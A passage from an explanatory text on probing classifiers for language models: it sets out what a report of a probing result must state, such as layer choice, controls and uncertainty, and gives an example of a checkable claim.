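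*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains behaviour by itself. The dispute matters little for probing, because both accounts require more than information, and a probing score is evidence only about information.

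### What a report must state

Readers can check a claim only if they know what would count against it. Lee and colleagues require anyone claiming linear representation to name the model, the place in the model, the property and the data, and to state whether the claim is about how the representation forms or how the model uses it. Belinkov recommends upper and lower bounds and suitable controls. Barez and colleagues ask for results across layers, random seeds and data splits, not just the highest score. The following list draws on these recommendations and the experiments on confounders.

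| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The trained network, the layer and the word position, and how the researcher chose the layer | Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the score |
| The training text and the number of training runs, if the claim concerns a design | Either can produce the difference between two networks |
| The property and the rule for labelling it | A different definition can turn a failure into a success |
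| The source, size, label shares and splits of the probing dataset | Repeated words, format or topic may predict the label |
| The probe's form, its training settings and its number of examples | Rankings can reverse with any of them |
| The baseline, the skyline and the control, with their scores | The score has no meaning without them |
| The uncertainty from test items and from retraining the probe | Small leads may be chance |
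| Whether the claim is that the property is decodable, more extractable or used | Only an intervention with its own control supports a claim about use |

For the invented models above, a checkable claim might read: "A linear probe trained on layer 6 representations of 10,000 labelled words from news articles correctly tags 92 per cent of new words for model A and 88 per cent for model B. Model A also leads on forum posts and across five retrainings of the probe." Another researcher could refute this by repeating the experiment and finding that A has no lead. The claim covers only linear probes, so an MLP probe that scores higher on B than on A would be consistent with it.
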